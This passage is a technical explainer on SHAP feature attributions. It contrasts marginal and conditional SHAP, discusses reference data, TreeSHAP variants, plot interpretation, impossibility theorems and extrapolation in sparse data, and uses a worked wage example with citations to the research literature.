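The model and C's prediction are the same in every row, and all five answers are correct, but they are answers to different questions. The non-graduates are a sensible reference for explaining why the model predicts a higher wage for C than for people without degrees, and the city residents for explaining what distinguishes C from other people in the city. Laberge and Pequignot describe SHAP values of this kind as answers to contrastive questions, such as why a model gives one person a higher risk of stroke than another.

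When features interact, the choice of reference can move all of one feature's credit to another. Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1 in the case being explained. With a reference of (0, 0), each feature gets half a point. With a reference of (1, 0), the first feature gets nothing and the second gets the full point, because only the second differs from the reference.

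Survey weights also affect SHAP values. If oversampled graduates made up 80% of the unweighted reference rows, the SHAP value for C's degree would be only 1.20 dollars, even though the model adds 6 dollars for a degree.

Computing SHAP values with a large reference dataset is slow, so analysts usually draw a random sample from it. The SHAP software's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 rows of this "background data", and Lundberg and colleagues used 200 in their 2019 experiments. Sampling adds noise, even when TreeSHAP computes the values exactly for the rows drawn. If half the population has a degree, the share in a random sample of 100 has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and an error of that size moves C's value for degree by about 30 cents. With 1,000 rows, the value moves by about 10 cents.

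Newer algorithms make much larger samples practical. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) describes one that counts how many reference rows share each pattern of splits, then does the calculation once per pattern. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) gives a running time of several days for the standard SHAP package, even with shallow trees, on a large fraud-detection dataset with the whole training set as the reference. It also reports that the pattern-counting approach makes exact values practical for deep trees.

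The version of TreeSHAP that runs also depends on whether the analyst supplies reference data. With the software's current default setting, TreeSHAP computes marginal SHAP values if reference data are supplied, and otherwise uses the training counts in the tree. Sarpong and Commey warn that the two versions give different values whenever features are correlated, so two people can run almost the same command on the same model and get different explanations.

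## What does a SHAP calculation assume about the features it leaves out?

The two versions of TreeSHAP disagree because they fill in missing features differently. According to Sarpong and Commey, how to fill them in often matters more than any other choice in the method.

*Marginal SHAP* draws the missing values from the whole reference dataset, and *conditional SHAP* only from people who share the known features. Write x_S for the person's own values of the features in S, and X for a random row of the data. The two payoffs are:

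- marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]
- conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S]

After this step, both payoffs go into the same Shapley formula. Features in social data are rarely independent, but when they are, people who match on some features have the same distribution of the others as everyone else, and the two payoffs are equal.

Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the conditional expectation, which is hard to estimate, but computed the marginal expectation as an approximation. According to *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional SHAP, this approximation can be misleading when features are highly dependent.

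### The city graduate again

For person C, the graduate who lives in the city, the payoffs are:

| Features known | Marginal payoff | Conditional payoff |
|---|---|---|
| none | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| degree | 17.5 | 18 |
| city | 15 | 16 |
| degree and city | 18 | 18 |

Both graduates live in the city and have a prediction of 18 dollars, so the conditional payoff for "degree" is 18. Three people live in the city, with predictions of 12, 18 and 18, so the conditional payoff for "city" is 16. Degree adds 3.5 dollars if it joins first and 2 if it joins second, while city adds 1.5 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second. Averaging over the two orders gives conditional SHAP values of +2.75 for degree and +0.75 for city, compared with marginal values of +3 and +0.5.

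City gets more credit because it carries information about degrees. Half of the four people are graduates, but two-thirds of the city residents are.

The difference is small for C, but for person A it reverses the ranking of the two features. A has no degree, lives outside the city and has a prediction of 10 dollars, 4.5 below the baseline. Marginal SHAP gives −3 for degree and −1.5 for city. Conditional SHAP gives −1.75 for degree and −2.75 for city, even though the model adds 6 dollars for a degree and only 2 for living in the city. In these data, anyone who lives outside the city also has no degree, so knowing that A lives outside the city is enough to predict 10 dollars.

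### Credit for a feature the model never uses

Janzing and colleagues reduce the disagreement to an example with two features. The model is f = x₁. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x₂ always equals x₁. For a case with both features equal to 1, the payoffs are:

| Features known | Marginal payoff | Conditional payoff |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
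| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |

Marginal SHAP gives 0.5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Conditional SHAP gives 0.25 to each, although the model never uses x₂, because knowing x₂ is enough to work out x₁ and therefore the prediction.

The same thing happens with real data. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) fitted a regression to data on 442 diabetes patients. The regression kept only three of the ten features, but conditional SHAP still gave non-zero values to the other seven. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could conclude that it is sensitive to a feature it ignores.

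Conditional values can also have an unexpected sign. Another of their examples uses the model f = 100x + y and three equally common cases, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). When x is 1, raising y from 0 to 1 raises the prediction from 100 to 101, but the conditional SHAP value of y falls from about +16 to about −8. This happens because y = 0 occurs only together with x = 1, so a low y indicates a high prediction.

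### The case for marginal SHAP

Janzing and colleagues think conditional SHAP is the wrong tool for explaining an algorithm. To find out what an input does to a program's output, we should change that input and leave the others unchanged. Conditional SHAP lets the other inputs change too, so it mixes the effect of one feature with the effects of features that tend to accompany it. In their view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation was better than the definition it approximated, and efforts to "improve" it are a mistake.

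This matters to a rejected loan applicant, who gains nothing from changing a feature the model doesn't use. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* tests this on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. It ranks each applicant's features by SHAP value, then replaces up to ten of them, one at a time, with their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when the ranking came from marginal SHAP than when it came from conditional SHAP.

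That result was almost guaranteed because the model was a logistic regression, which is linear in the log-odds. Each marginal SHAP value therefore equals the amount by which the log-odds fall when that feature is set to its mean. The test still fairly illustrates what an applicant could lose by following the conditional ranking.

### The case for conditional SHAP

Suppose x₁ in the two-feature example is a person's sex, and x₂ is a feature that always matches it. A developer could replace the model f = x₁ with f = x₂ without changing any prediction. The marginal SHAP value for sex would drop from 0.5 to 0, while the conditional values would stay at 0.25 for both features.

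Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) did something close to this in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it by penalizing its dependence on sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data, yet its overall marginal SHAP value for sex was zero. The conditional values were similar for both networks. An auditor who saw only the marginal values could wrongly conclude that the adjusted network treated men and women much more equally.

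Another argument against marginal SHAP is that it combines feature values that may never occur together, so it relies on extrapolation. Conditional SHAP, if estimated well, uses only realistic cases. Frye and colleagues simulated data with 20 features, where outliers were cases whose first five features didn't fit the other 15. They counted an explanation as correct if those five features had the five largest SHAP values. Between a quarter and two-thirds of the marginal explanations failed, depending on how noisy the data were, and far fewer of the conditional ones did.

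Conditional SHAP also has a clear meaning for someone more interested in the population than the model. If the model is as good as possible, f(X) is E[Y | X], and the conditional payoff becomes E[Y | X_S], the best prediction of the outcome from the features in S alone. A SHAP value then measures how much a feature reveals about the outcome. Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data about drug use, using ten yes-or-no features to predict LSD use. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. These averages agreed with the conditional SHAP values from a single forest that used all ten features.

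A biologist looking for relevant genes may prefer conditional SHAP. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* uses measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depends on 40 of them. The model was a lasso, a regression that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional SHAP spread the credit over the whole group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the ranking from marginal SHAP.

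An elastic net, a regression that tends to keep correlated features together, gave much the same benefit with marginal SHAP. It took seconds to fit, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours. A researcher who wants credit shared among correlated features can therefore get it by choosing a different model.

### Which features count?

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP a "catch-22". Marginal SHAP relies on unrealistic cases, while conditional SHAP depends on which features the analyst includes, even ones the model ignores.

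They show this by adding an exact copy of a feature. In the wage example, suppose the dataset also records whether each person votes in the city, and the answer always matches where they live. The model doesn't use it. Person C's values become:

| Feature | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP, without the copy | Conditional SHAP, with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| degree | +3 | +2.75 | +2.5 |
| lives in the city | +0.5 | +0.75 | +0.5 |
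| votes in the city | 0 | – | +0.5 |

The new column adds no information and changes no predictions, but it reduces the degree's credit by 25 cents. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could reach different results in this way.

Exact copies are rare, but surveys often contain several measures of nearly the same thing. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* describes a model of five-year mortality, based on a health survey of 25,535 people, that did not use body mass index. When the analysts included body mass index in the conditional calculation anyway, it received credit and the other features became relatively less important.

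### Estimating conditional values

Matches are easy to find with four people and two yes-or-no features, but a real dataset may contain nobody else with a person's exact income. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the case where every one of a person's values is unique. Once any feature is known, the only match is the person being explained, so the payoff equals the full prediction. Whichever feature joins first therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature the same SHAP value, whatever the model does. Accepting near matches avoids this, but the SHAP values then depend on how near a match has to be.

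*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) adapts KernelSHAP to use estimated conditional distributions. The first method assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution. The second keeps each feature's own distribution and uses the normal only to model how the features are related. The third gives more weight to people who resemble the person whose prediction is being explained. This third method works well when only a few features are known, so the paper also combines it with one of the normal-based methods, which is used when more are known. In a simulation with three features and a linear model, all the paper's methods beat ordinary KernelSHAP once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05.

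Aas and colleagues measured error as distance from the true conditional values, so this experiment cannot show which kind of SHAP is better. Janzing and colleagues found marginal SHAP more accurate in experiments with linear models. They took the marginal formula as the correct answer, so each group showed that its method is better at estimating its own target.

The version of TreeSHAP that needs no reference data uses the training counts in the tree instead, but it doesn't reliably estimate conditional values. For example, two trees can make the same predictions for the four people in the wage example but give C different TreeSHAP values. The first tree splits on degree and then splits the non-graduates by city, and this version of TreeSHAP gives C 3.25 dollars for degree and 0.25 for city. The second splits on city and then splits the city residents by degree, and C gets 1.75 for each feature.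 The conditional values for both trees are 2.75 for degree and 0.75 for city. In Frye and colleagues' drug-use data, TreeSHAP's results were closer to the marginal values than to the conditional ones.

A newer approach estimates each conditional payoff, which is the average of f(X) among people with the same known features, by regressing the model's predictions on those features. The difficulty is that each subset of features needs its own regression. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, used TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. It takes a new dataset as input and makes predictions without further training.

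Conditional SHAP is becoming more practical, but the best estimator depends on the model being explained. TabPFN gave the best estimates on three of the five real datasets. On one of them, with eight features describing abalone (a shellfish), it was slightly better than the best earlier method and took 4 minutes instead of about 12 hours, though on different hardware. It did less well on tree-based models. On a dataset of wine ratings, its lowest error was 0.129, compared with 0.071 for random forest regressions and 0.145 for ignoring the dependence between features. A census dataset with 14 features has 16,384 feature subsets, and the most thorough TabPFN runs still took almost three days to explain predictions for 162 people.

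### Choosing between them

The arguments above support the view in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the application. Marginal SHAP shows which inputs moved a prediction. Conditional SHAP is more useful for learning what the features reveal about the outcome, or for finding features that stand in for a protected characteristic such as sex, but it cannot show by itself that the model uses any of those features. The field has not settled on a general answer, as *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) acknowledges. Papers that report "SHAP values" should therefore state whether they are marginal or conditional. If features are strongly correlated, computing both is worthwhile, since a large gap shows that the credit depends heavily on how the calculation treats overlapping information.

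Asking users which version they prefer doesn't settle which one to use either. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight variants, including marginal and conditional SHAP. Its 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews, each with one of the variants or no explanation. No variant reliably improved the accuracy of their decisions. Compared with no explanation, marginal SHAP raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 11%, which was within the range of chance. Conditional SHAP raised those odds by 58%, which is a reason for caution because accuracy didn't reliably improve with it.

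The comparison was not entirely even, because the study used a fast approximation for every variant, and the conditional explanations that participants saw were rougher than the marginal ones. The approximation gave the same top feature as a slower reference calculation 80% of the time for marginal SHAP, but only 63% for conditional SHAP.

### What "interventional" means

Researchers and software often call marginal SHAP "interventional". Janzing and colleagues use the word to mean changing the inputs entered into the program and observing its output. They distinguish these inputs from a person's true features. For example, an analyst can enter "degree" for person B, who doesn't have one, and the model will return a new prediction, but B's education and wage stay the same. The name can therefore mislead readers into thinking that marginal SHAP measures what would happen if someone changed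 the world.

In causal notation, do(X_S = x_S) means setting the features in S to these values rather than observing them. Janzing and colleagues show that the marginal payoff equals E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] if "do" refers to the program's inputs. This holds however education, residence and wages affect one another, because the only causal assumption is that the inputs determine the output, which is true of any program.

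Changing one feature in the world can change others. If graduates move to cities for work, giving someone a degree may also change where they live. Marginal SHAP leaves out this indirect effect because it changes the degree but draws the city from the whole dataset. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows this for linear models and proposes a version that uses a causal graph. Conditional SHAP lets the city vary with the degree, but it does so whether the degree led to the move, growing up in a city led to the degree, or something else caused both. Person C's marginal values are +3 and +0.5 under every causal explanation that fits the wage table, including the one in which a degree has no effect on wages.

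## What do the sign, size and ranking of SHAP values tell a reader?

The sign of a SHAP value shows whether a feature moved one prediction above or below the baseline. Readers often take it for the direction of the feature's effect, as if a negative value meant that more of the feature lowers the prediction. The wage example shows why this is a mistake. These are the marginal SHAP values, in dollars, with all four people as the reference data:

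| Person | Degree | City |
|---|---|---|
| A (no degree, outside the city) | −3 | −1.5 |
| B (no degree, city) | −3 | +0.5 |
| C (degree, city) | +3 | +0.5 |
| D (degree, city) | +3 | +0.5 |

Living in the city always adds 2 dollars to the predicted wage. A's value for city is negative because A lives outside the city, so A's predicted wage doesn't include those 2 dollars.

### Sign and slope

Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models explains these signs. Kumar and colleagues derive it in a few steps. Write the model as f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ. Before feature j joins a group of known features, the payoff includes its average contribution, βⱼE[Xⱼ]. After it joins, the payoff includes the person's own contribution, βⱼxⱼ, and every other term stays the same. The feature therefore adds the same amount whenever it joins, and averaging over the orders changes nothing:

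φⱼ = βⱼ × (xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]).

A positive value can thus come from a positive coefficient and an above-average feature value, or from a negative coefficient and a below-average one. Someone exactly at the mean gets zero, however large the coefficient, so a zero for one person is no evidence that the model ignores the feature. But marginal SHAP always gives zero to a feature the model ignores, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes.

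Counting positive and negative values doesn't help either. City has a positive value for three of the four people only because three of them live in the city. The four values add up to zero, as they must in any additive model if the people being explained are also the reference data.

When the model is curved, a reader can't tell from the sign of a SHAP value whether the prediction rises or falls with the feature, even if they know that the person is above the mean. Kumar and colleagues use the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average prediction is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets a prediction of 2 and a SHAP value of +2, but 2 is the highest prediction the model can make, so a higher x would lower it. At x = 2 the SHAP value is still positive, at +1, although the prediction is now falling as x rises.

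### Reading the four common plots

A *waterfall plot* explains a single prediction. The plot for person C starts at the baseline of 14.5 dollars at the bottom, moves right by 0.5 for city and by 3 for degree, and ends at 18. SHAP's software sorts the rows by size, not by the order in which the model uses the features. By default the plot has ten rows, and the last one combines all the smallest contributions. These may cancel out, so the combined bar can be shorter than several of the contributions in it.

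The *waterfall plot* page of SHAP's documentation applies this to a boosted-tree model that predicts whether people earned more than $50,000 a year in the 1990s. The plot's units are log-odds, the default for this kind of classifier, so equal steps can mean different changes in probability, as with a partial dependence curve in log-odds. The predicted probability is below 50% if the final total is negative, but not necessarily if the bar for one feature is negative.

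In the documentation's example, a capital gain of $2,174 greatly reduces one person's predicted chance of a high income. A plot of everyone's values shows that small gains lower the prediction more than having no gain does. A single waterfall plot can't show this pattern, so a reader who sees only that plot could wrongly conclude that the model treats investment profits in general as a sign of low income. The documentation doesn't explain the pattern, and recommends training the model more carefully and refitting it on resampled data before trying to explain it.

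A *beeswarm plot* shows the SHAP values of many people at once. Each row is a feature and each dot is a person. The dot's position shows the SHAP value, and its colour shows the feature's value, usually red for high and blue for low. In the wage example, the row for degree has two blue dots at −3 and two red ones at +3. The row for city has one blue dot at −1.5 and three red ones at +0.5. The colours show the direction of the relationship, which the sign alone does not. If the red dots are on the right and the blue dots on the left, higher feature values go with higher SHAP values. If the red and blue dots are both on the right and the colours in between are on the left, the relationship is U-shaped.

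A *scatter plot* shows one feature, with its value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. It is the best of the four plots for seeing a threshold or a curve. SHAP's documentation describes it as a richer version of a partial dependence plot. When people with the same feature value have different SHAP values, their dots spread out vertically, and the documentation attributes this spread to interactions.

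The *bar plot* reduces each feature to one number, usually its mean absolute SHAP value. It is the easiest to read, but it doesn't show the direction or shape of the relationship between a feature and the model's predictions.

### How SHAP values relate to partial dependence

In an additive model, the scatter plot and the partial dependence curve contain the same information. Such a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, with gⱼ as the function for feature j. By the same argument as in the linear case, the marginal SHAP value is gⱼ(xⱼ) − E[gⱼ(Xⱼ)]. This is the height of the partial dependence curve at the person's value minus the average prediction, so the dots in the scatter plot lie exactly on the centred curve. For degree in the wage example, the partial dependence values are 11.5 and 17.5 dollars and the average prediction is 14.5, which gives SHAP values of −3 and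 +3.

If the model has interactions, the SHAP value has extra terms:

φⱼ = [PDⱼ(xⱼ) − baseline] + ½ × (two-feature interactions) + ⅓ × (three-feature interactions) + …

The sums include only interactions that involve feature j. A two-feature interaction is the two-feature partial dependence, measured from the baseline, minus what each feature contributes on its own. SHAP splits each interaction equally among the features involved.

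The earlier model of degrees and job types is an extreme case. Its partial dependence curve for degree was flat at 15 dollars, although a degree changed every prediction by 6. The marginal SHAP values are:

| Person | Job | Degree | Prediction | SHAP value, degree | SHAP value, job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | office | no | 12 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| B | trade | no | 18 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| C | office | yes | 18 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
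| D | trade | yes | 12 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The scatter plot for degree has dots at both −1.5 and +1.5 for graduates and for non-graduates, so it shows the interaction that the flat curve does not show. But the size of the values is misleading. A and C both work in offices and differ only in the degree, which adds 6 dollars to the prediction, yet their SHAP values for degree differ by only 3 dollars. The other 3 dollars appear as a difference in their values for job, although A and C do the same job.

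Kumar and colleagues show that sharing credit equally among features can remove almost all the information from SHAP values. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets the same SHAP value for a given prediction, whatever its own value is. For example, if two features equal 10 and 1, the prediction is 10 and each feature gets 5. But raising the first feature by one would raise the prediction to 11, while raising the second by one would raise it to 20.

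These links hold for marginal SHAP, which *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) says the most widely used packages compute. With conditional SHAP, correlated features can produce vertical spread even without an interaction. In the original wage model, which has no interactions, the conditional values for degree are −1.75 for A and −3.75 for B, although neither has a degree. Sampling error in KernelSHAP can also add spread. A reader should check which version of SHAP the plot uses before looking for an interaction.

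### What an importance ranking measures

The mean absolute SHAP value for degree in the original wage model is 3 dollars, because everyone's value is either −3 or +3. For city it is (1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.75 dollars. Degree therefore looks four times as important as city in the ranking, although its coefficient is only three times as large. The ratios differ because the four people split evenly on degrees, but three of them live in the city, so most people are close to the city average.

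For a yes-or-no feature in a linear model, the mean absolute SHAP value is the size of the coefficient times 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who have the feature. The factor 2p(1 − p) is largest when half of people have it. Suppose one worker in 100 holds a licence that adds 30 dollars an hour to the predicted wage. The licence's mean absolute value is 30 × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.59 dollars, so it would rank below a feature like city that adds only 2 dollars, even though it raises the predicted wage of the people who hold it far more than any other feature in the model.

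The ranking of SHAP values shows how much each feature contributes to the differences between predictions in a particular dataset. In a sample that contained only graduates, the importance of a degree would be zero. Because the ranking depends on the data, it doesn't change with the units, as a ranking of raw coefficients does. If an analyst records age in months instead of years, the coefficient in a linear model becomes 12 times smaller and the differences from the mean become 12 times larger, so the SHAP values stay the same.

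The calculation never uses the wages people actually earn, so a feature can rank high in an overfitted model without improving predictions on new data. Refitting the model can also reorder the features. In an example from *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), income and another feature each rank first in about half of 20 refits. A high rank is not evidence that changing the feature would change anyone's wage.

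### What one SHAP value can reveal about the model

Applicants and auditors often want to know what the model would predict if one input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a SHAP value may reveal nothing about this. Two wage models that use only age can illustrate the idea behind the proof. Both predict 20 dollars at age 40 and have an average prediction of 15 dollars, so age gets a SHAP value of +5 for a 40-year-old in both. Yet the predicted wage could be rising with age at 40 in one model and falling in the other. Two models could also make identical predictions between the ages of 35 and 45 but give different SHAP values at 40, because they predict different wages for pensioners and so have different averages.

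The theorem extends this to models with many features. It covers SHAP and every other method whose values add up to the prediction minus the baseline and which treats each feature separately in an additive model. Suppose a reader sees only a feature's SHAP value for one case and uses some rule to decide between two descriptions of the model near that case, such as "rising" and "falling". The rule's guaranteed success rates for rising models and for falling models add up to at most 100%, which a coin toss also achieves.

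The theorem assumes that some of the reference data lie outside the neighbourhood of the case, which is almost always true, and that the model comes from a class flexible enough to vary freely outside that neighbourhood, as neural networks can. Linear models are an exception, since a reader who knows the person's value for a feature and the feature's mean can divide the SHAP value by the difference between the two to get the coefficient. The success rates are worst cases over all the models in the class, so the theorem doesn't show how often SHAP misleads people about the models they fit in practice.

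Bilodeau and colleagues studied a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random. They show that, under a condition on the reference data, the SHAP value and the slope have different signs in between a quarter and a half of these models. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tabular and three of images. For 20 cases per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the predictions. In almost every experiment, SHAP values were close to useless for predicting whether raising a feature would raise the prediction, or whether the prediction was unusually sensitive to the feature.

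The result about direction is weaker evidence than it looks. The test took a high SHAP value to mean that raising the feature would raise the prediction. With a cut-off of zero, that rule would be right only about half the time even for a linear model with symmetrically distributed features, because half of the people are below the mean. The experiment confirms that the sign of a SHAP value is not the sign of the slope, but a reader who also looked at the feature's value might do better. The result about sensitivity is more damaging, because people take a large SHAP value to mean that a feature matters and a small one to mean that it doesn't. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and others took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival.

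Their remedy is to change the input and run the model again. An ICE curve does this for one person and one feature. The theorem is also about a single case, whereas a scatter plot of SHAP values combines many. In an additive model, the dots trace the curve wherever there are enough people, so readers can see the slope even though no single dot reveals it.

### When the deciding feature gets zero

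A second line of criticism comes from researchers who explain models with formal logic. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that exact Shapley values can give credit to features that are irrelevant to a prediction and none to features that are relevant. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with a model that has two yes-or-no features and four equally common cases:

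| x₁ | x₂ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the first row, x₁ is 1, so the prediction is 1 whatever the value of x₂. Yet x₁ gets a SHAP value of 0 and x₂ gets 0.25. If x₁ joins first, it raises the payoff from the average prediction of 0.75 to 1, and x₂ then adds nothing. If x₂ joins first, it raises the payoff from 0.75 to 1.25, and x₁ then lowers it to 1. The contributions of x₁ are therefore +0.25 and −0.25, which average 0, and those of x₂ are +0.5 and 0, which average 0.25.

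The features are independent in this example, so marginal and conditional SHAP give the same values. Létoffé and colleagues also describe versions with continuous features and smooth predictions, so the problem isn't limited to small tables. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva and others, 2025) traces the problem to the averages used to compute SHAP values, which predictions in regions with no bearing on the case can shift. In the example, x₂ gets its credit from the two rows where x₁ is 0.

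Part of this criticism applies only to models with interactions. In an additive model, a feature that cannot change the prediction in one case cannot change it in any case, so its marginal SHAP value is zero. But even in an additive model, a feature that does matter can get a value of zero. In a linear wage model, for example, schooling gets zero for someone with exactly average schooling.

Létoffé and colleagues define a feature as relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. They call SHAP values misleading if any relevant feature gets zero or any irrelevant feature gets a nonzero value. Their alternative, nuSHAP, keeps the Shapley formula but changes the payoff to 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example, x₁ then gets all the credit.

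They compared the two methods' rankings on 11 datasets, using a score that runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top three features. They conclude that the rankings are essentially uncorrelated and that scientists should reassess the most significant findings that rest on SHAP, but the scores are more mixed than that. The average was 0 for images of handwritten digits, 0.53 for one logistic regression and 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises. A low score also can't show which method is at fault, since the two measure different things.

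A good reply to both groups of critics is that SHAP values address a different question, which Kumar and colleagues express as "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?" In the example, the prediction of 1 is above the average of 0.75, and cases with x₂ = 1 have higher predictions on average than cases with x₂ = 0. Giving x₂ some credit is therefore a reasonable answer to that question, even though changing x₂ would not change the prediction in this case. Bilodeau and colleagues accept part of this point, writing that making the values add up to a meaningful total is generally poorly suited to questions about changing an input. Sarpong and Commey likewise argue that asking which attribution method is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

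The reply defends how SHAP values are calculated, but few readers are asking the question those values answer. Kumar and colleagues object that the average prediction may not be one anyone would expect, and in the wage example nobody has a predicted wage of 14.5 dollars. They also cite research by Kaur and others in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP shows but still used it to judge whether a model was ready to deploy.

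*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) argues that whoever supplies the explanation should be responsible for preventing such mistakes. SHAP values can be uninformative about a complex model even if it has no interactions, the paper argues, because the values may change sharply between similar cases. Someone reading one explanation can't tell whether the model is simple enough for that explanation to be trustworthy. The paper therefore proposes adding an explanation card that describes how stable the values are around that case, whether they are connected to the prediction, and which conclusions the reader can and cannot draw.

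## Why do both tools become unreliable where data are sparse?

Partial dependence curves and marginal SHAP values both depend on predictions for people who don't exist. In the wage example, the curve for "degree" needs a predicted wage for a graduate outside the city, and the data contain no such person. The formula predicts 16 dollars an hour. A second model could predict 22:

f₂(degree, city) = 10 + 12 × degree + 2 × city − 6 × degree × city.

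This model predicts 10, 12, 18 and 18 dollars for the four people, exactly as the first one does, so their wages give no reason to prefer either model, but the explanations differ. A degree now raises the partial dependence curve by 7.50 dollars instead of 6, and living in the city lowers the average prediction by 1 dollar instead of raising it by 2. Person C's marginal SHAP value changes from +3 to +3.75 for degree and from +0.5 to −0.25 for city. C's conditional SHAP values stay the same because they use only combinations that occur in the data. The second model predicts 2 dollars more for B, who lives in the city, than for A, who differs only in living outside it, yet a reader of the changed explanations might conclude that the model penalises city residents.

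One invented wage has this much influence because the calculations use it repeatedly. It supplies one of the four values averaged for "degree = 1" and two of the four averaged for "city = 0", because C and D both become graduates outside the city.

### Thin tails and empty combinations

Sparse data in a single feature are easy to see. If a survey includes few people over 70, the rug under an age curve thins out there, and readers know to distrust that part of the curve. An empty combination of features is harder to spot, because each value may be common by itself. In the wage example, the rug for "degree" has two marks at 0 and two at 1, so it looks balanced. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both gender and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column to measure its importance requires predictions for pregnant men as often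 as for pregnant women.

Collecting more data fills in the thin tail of a distribution, but it can't provide examples of a combination of feature values that never occurs. The number of possible but rare combinations grows with every feature the analyst adds. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations and twenty have more than a million, so a survey of 10,000 people covers less than 1% of the combinations of twenty features.

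### How models fill the gaps

Linear regression extends its fitted line or plane into regions without data. Fitted to the four wages without an interaction term, it must predict 16 dollars for a graduate outside the city, because the three combinations in the data determine all three of its coefficients. That prediction assumes that the effects of degree and city are additive, which these data provide no way to test.

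A tree places every new case in one of its existing groups. Its prediction is flat beyond the last split on a feature, so a tree whose highest split on age is at 60 treats a 65-year-old and a 90-year-old alike. For a combination of features that nobody in the data has, such as a graduate outside the city, the prediction depends on the order of the splits, even between trees that fit the four people perfectly. A tree that splits on degree first doesn't split the graduates again, because they all live in the city, so it predicts 18 dollars for any graduate. A tree that splits on city first groups everyone outside the city with A and predicts 10 dollars.

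| Model | Prediction for a graduate outside the city | Rise in partial dependence, degree | Rise in partial dependence, city | C's SHAP value, degree | C's SHAP value, city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear regression | 16 | +6 | +2 | +3 | +0.5 |
| tree, degree first | 18 | +6.5 | +1 | +3.25 | +0.25 |
| tree, city first | 10 | +4.5 | +5 | +2.25 | +1.25 |
| second wage model | 22 | +7.5 | −1 | +3.75 | −0.25 |

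Hooker and Mentch tested random forests on two features with a correlation of 0.9. The outcome was the first feature plus a little noise, and the second feature had no effect. They fitted forests to 100 simulated datasets of 200 cases each. Where there were data, the forests mostly got this right. In the two empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, their predictions also changed with the second feature. A forest averages the predictions of many trees, and some trees had reached these corners through splits on the second feature, so their predictions came from cases at the opposite end of the first feature's range. ICE curves for the second feature therefore showed an effect that didn't exist.

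Neural networks failed differently in the same test. A network has no simple rule for regions without data, and its predictions there can depend on details such as its random starting weights. The predictions of 100 networks varied much more away from the data than near them. An analyst who fits only one network sees a single smooth curve, which doesn't show this variation.

Hooker and Mentch also ran a larger simulation with ten features and a linear outcome. Five features had a coefficient of 1, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9. They shuffled each feature's column in turn and measured how much the model's error rose, a common way to rank features. Over 50 datasets of 2,000 cases, the two correlated features ranked above the other three with the same coefficient in both random forests and neural networks, and frequently above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. When all the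 features were independent, the rankings were correct. In a related simulation with strong correlations and up to 5,000 cases, the exaggeration shrank as the sample grew.

Linear regression ranked the features correctly throughout, but it had the advantage that the true formula was linear, so it extrapolated correctly. Shuffling is a different calculation from SHAP. The finding still matters because marginal SHAP and partial dependence use the same kind of unrealistic rows, and the networks' partial dependence curves also varied more between datasets when the features were correlated.

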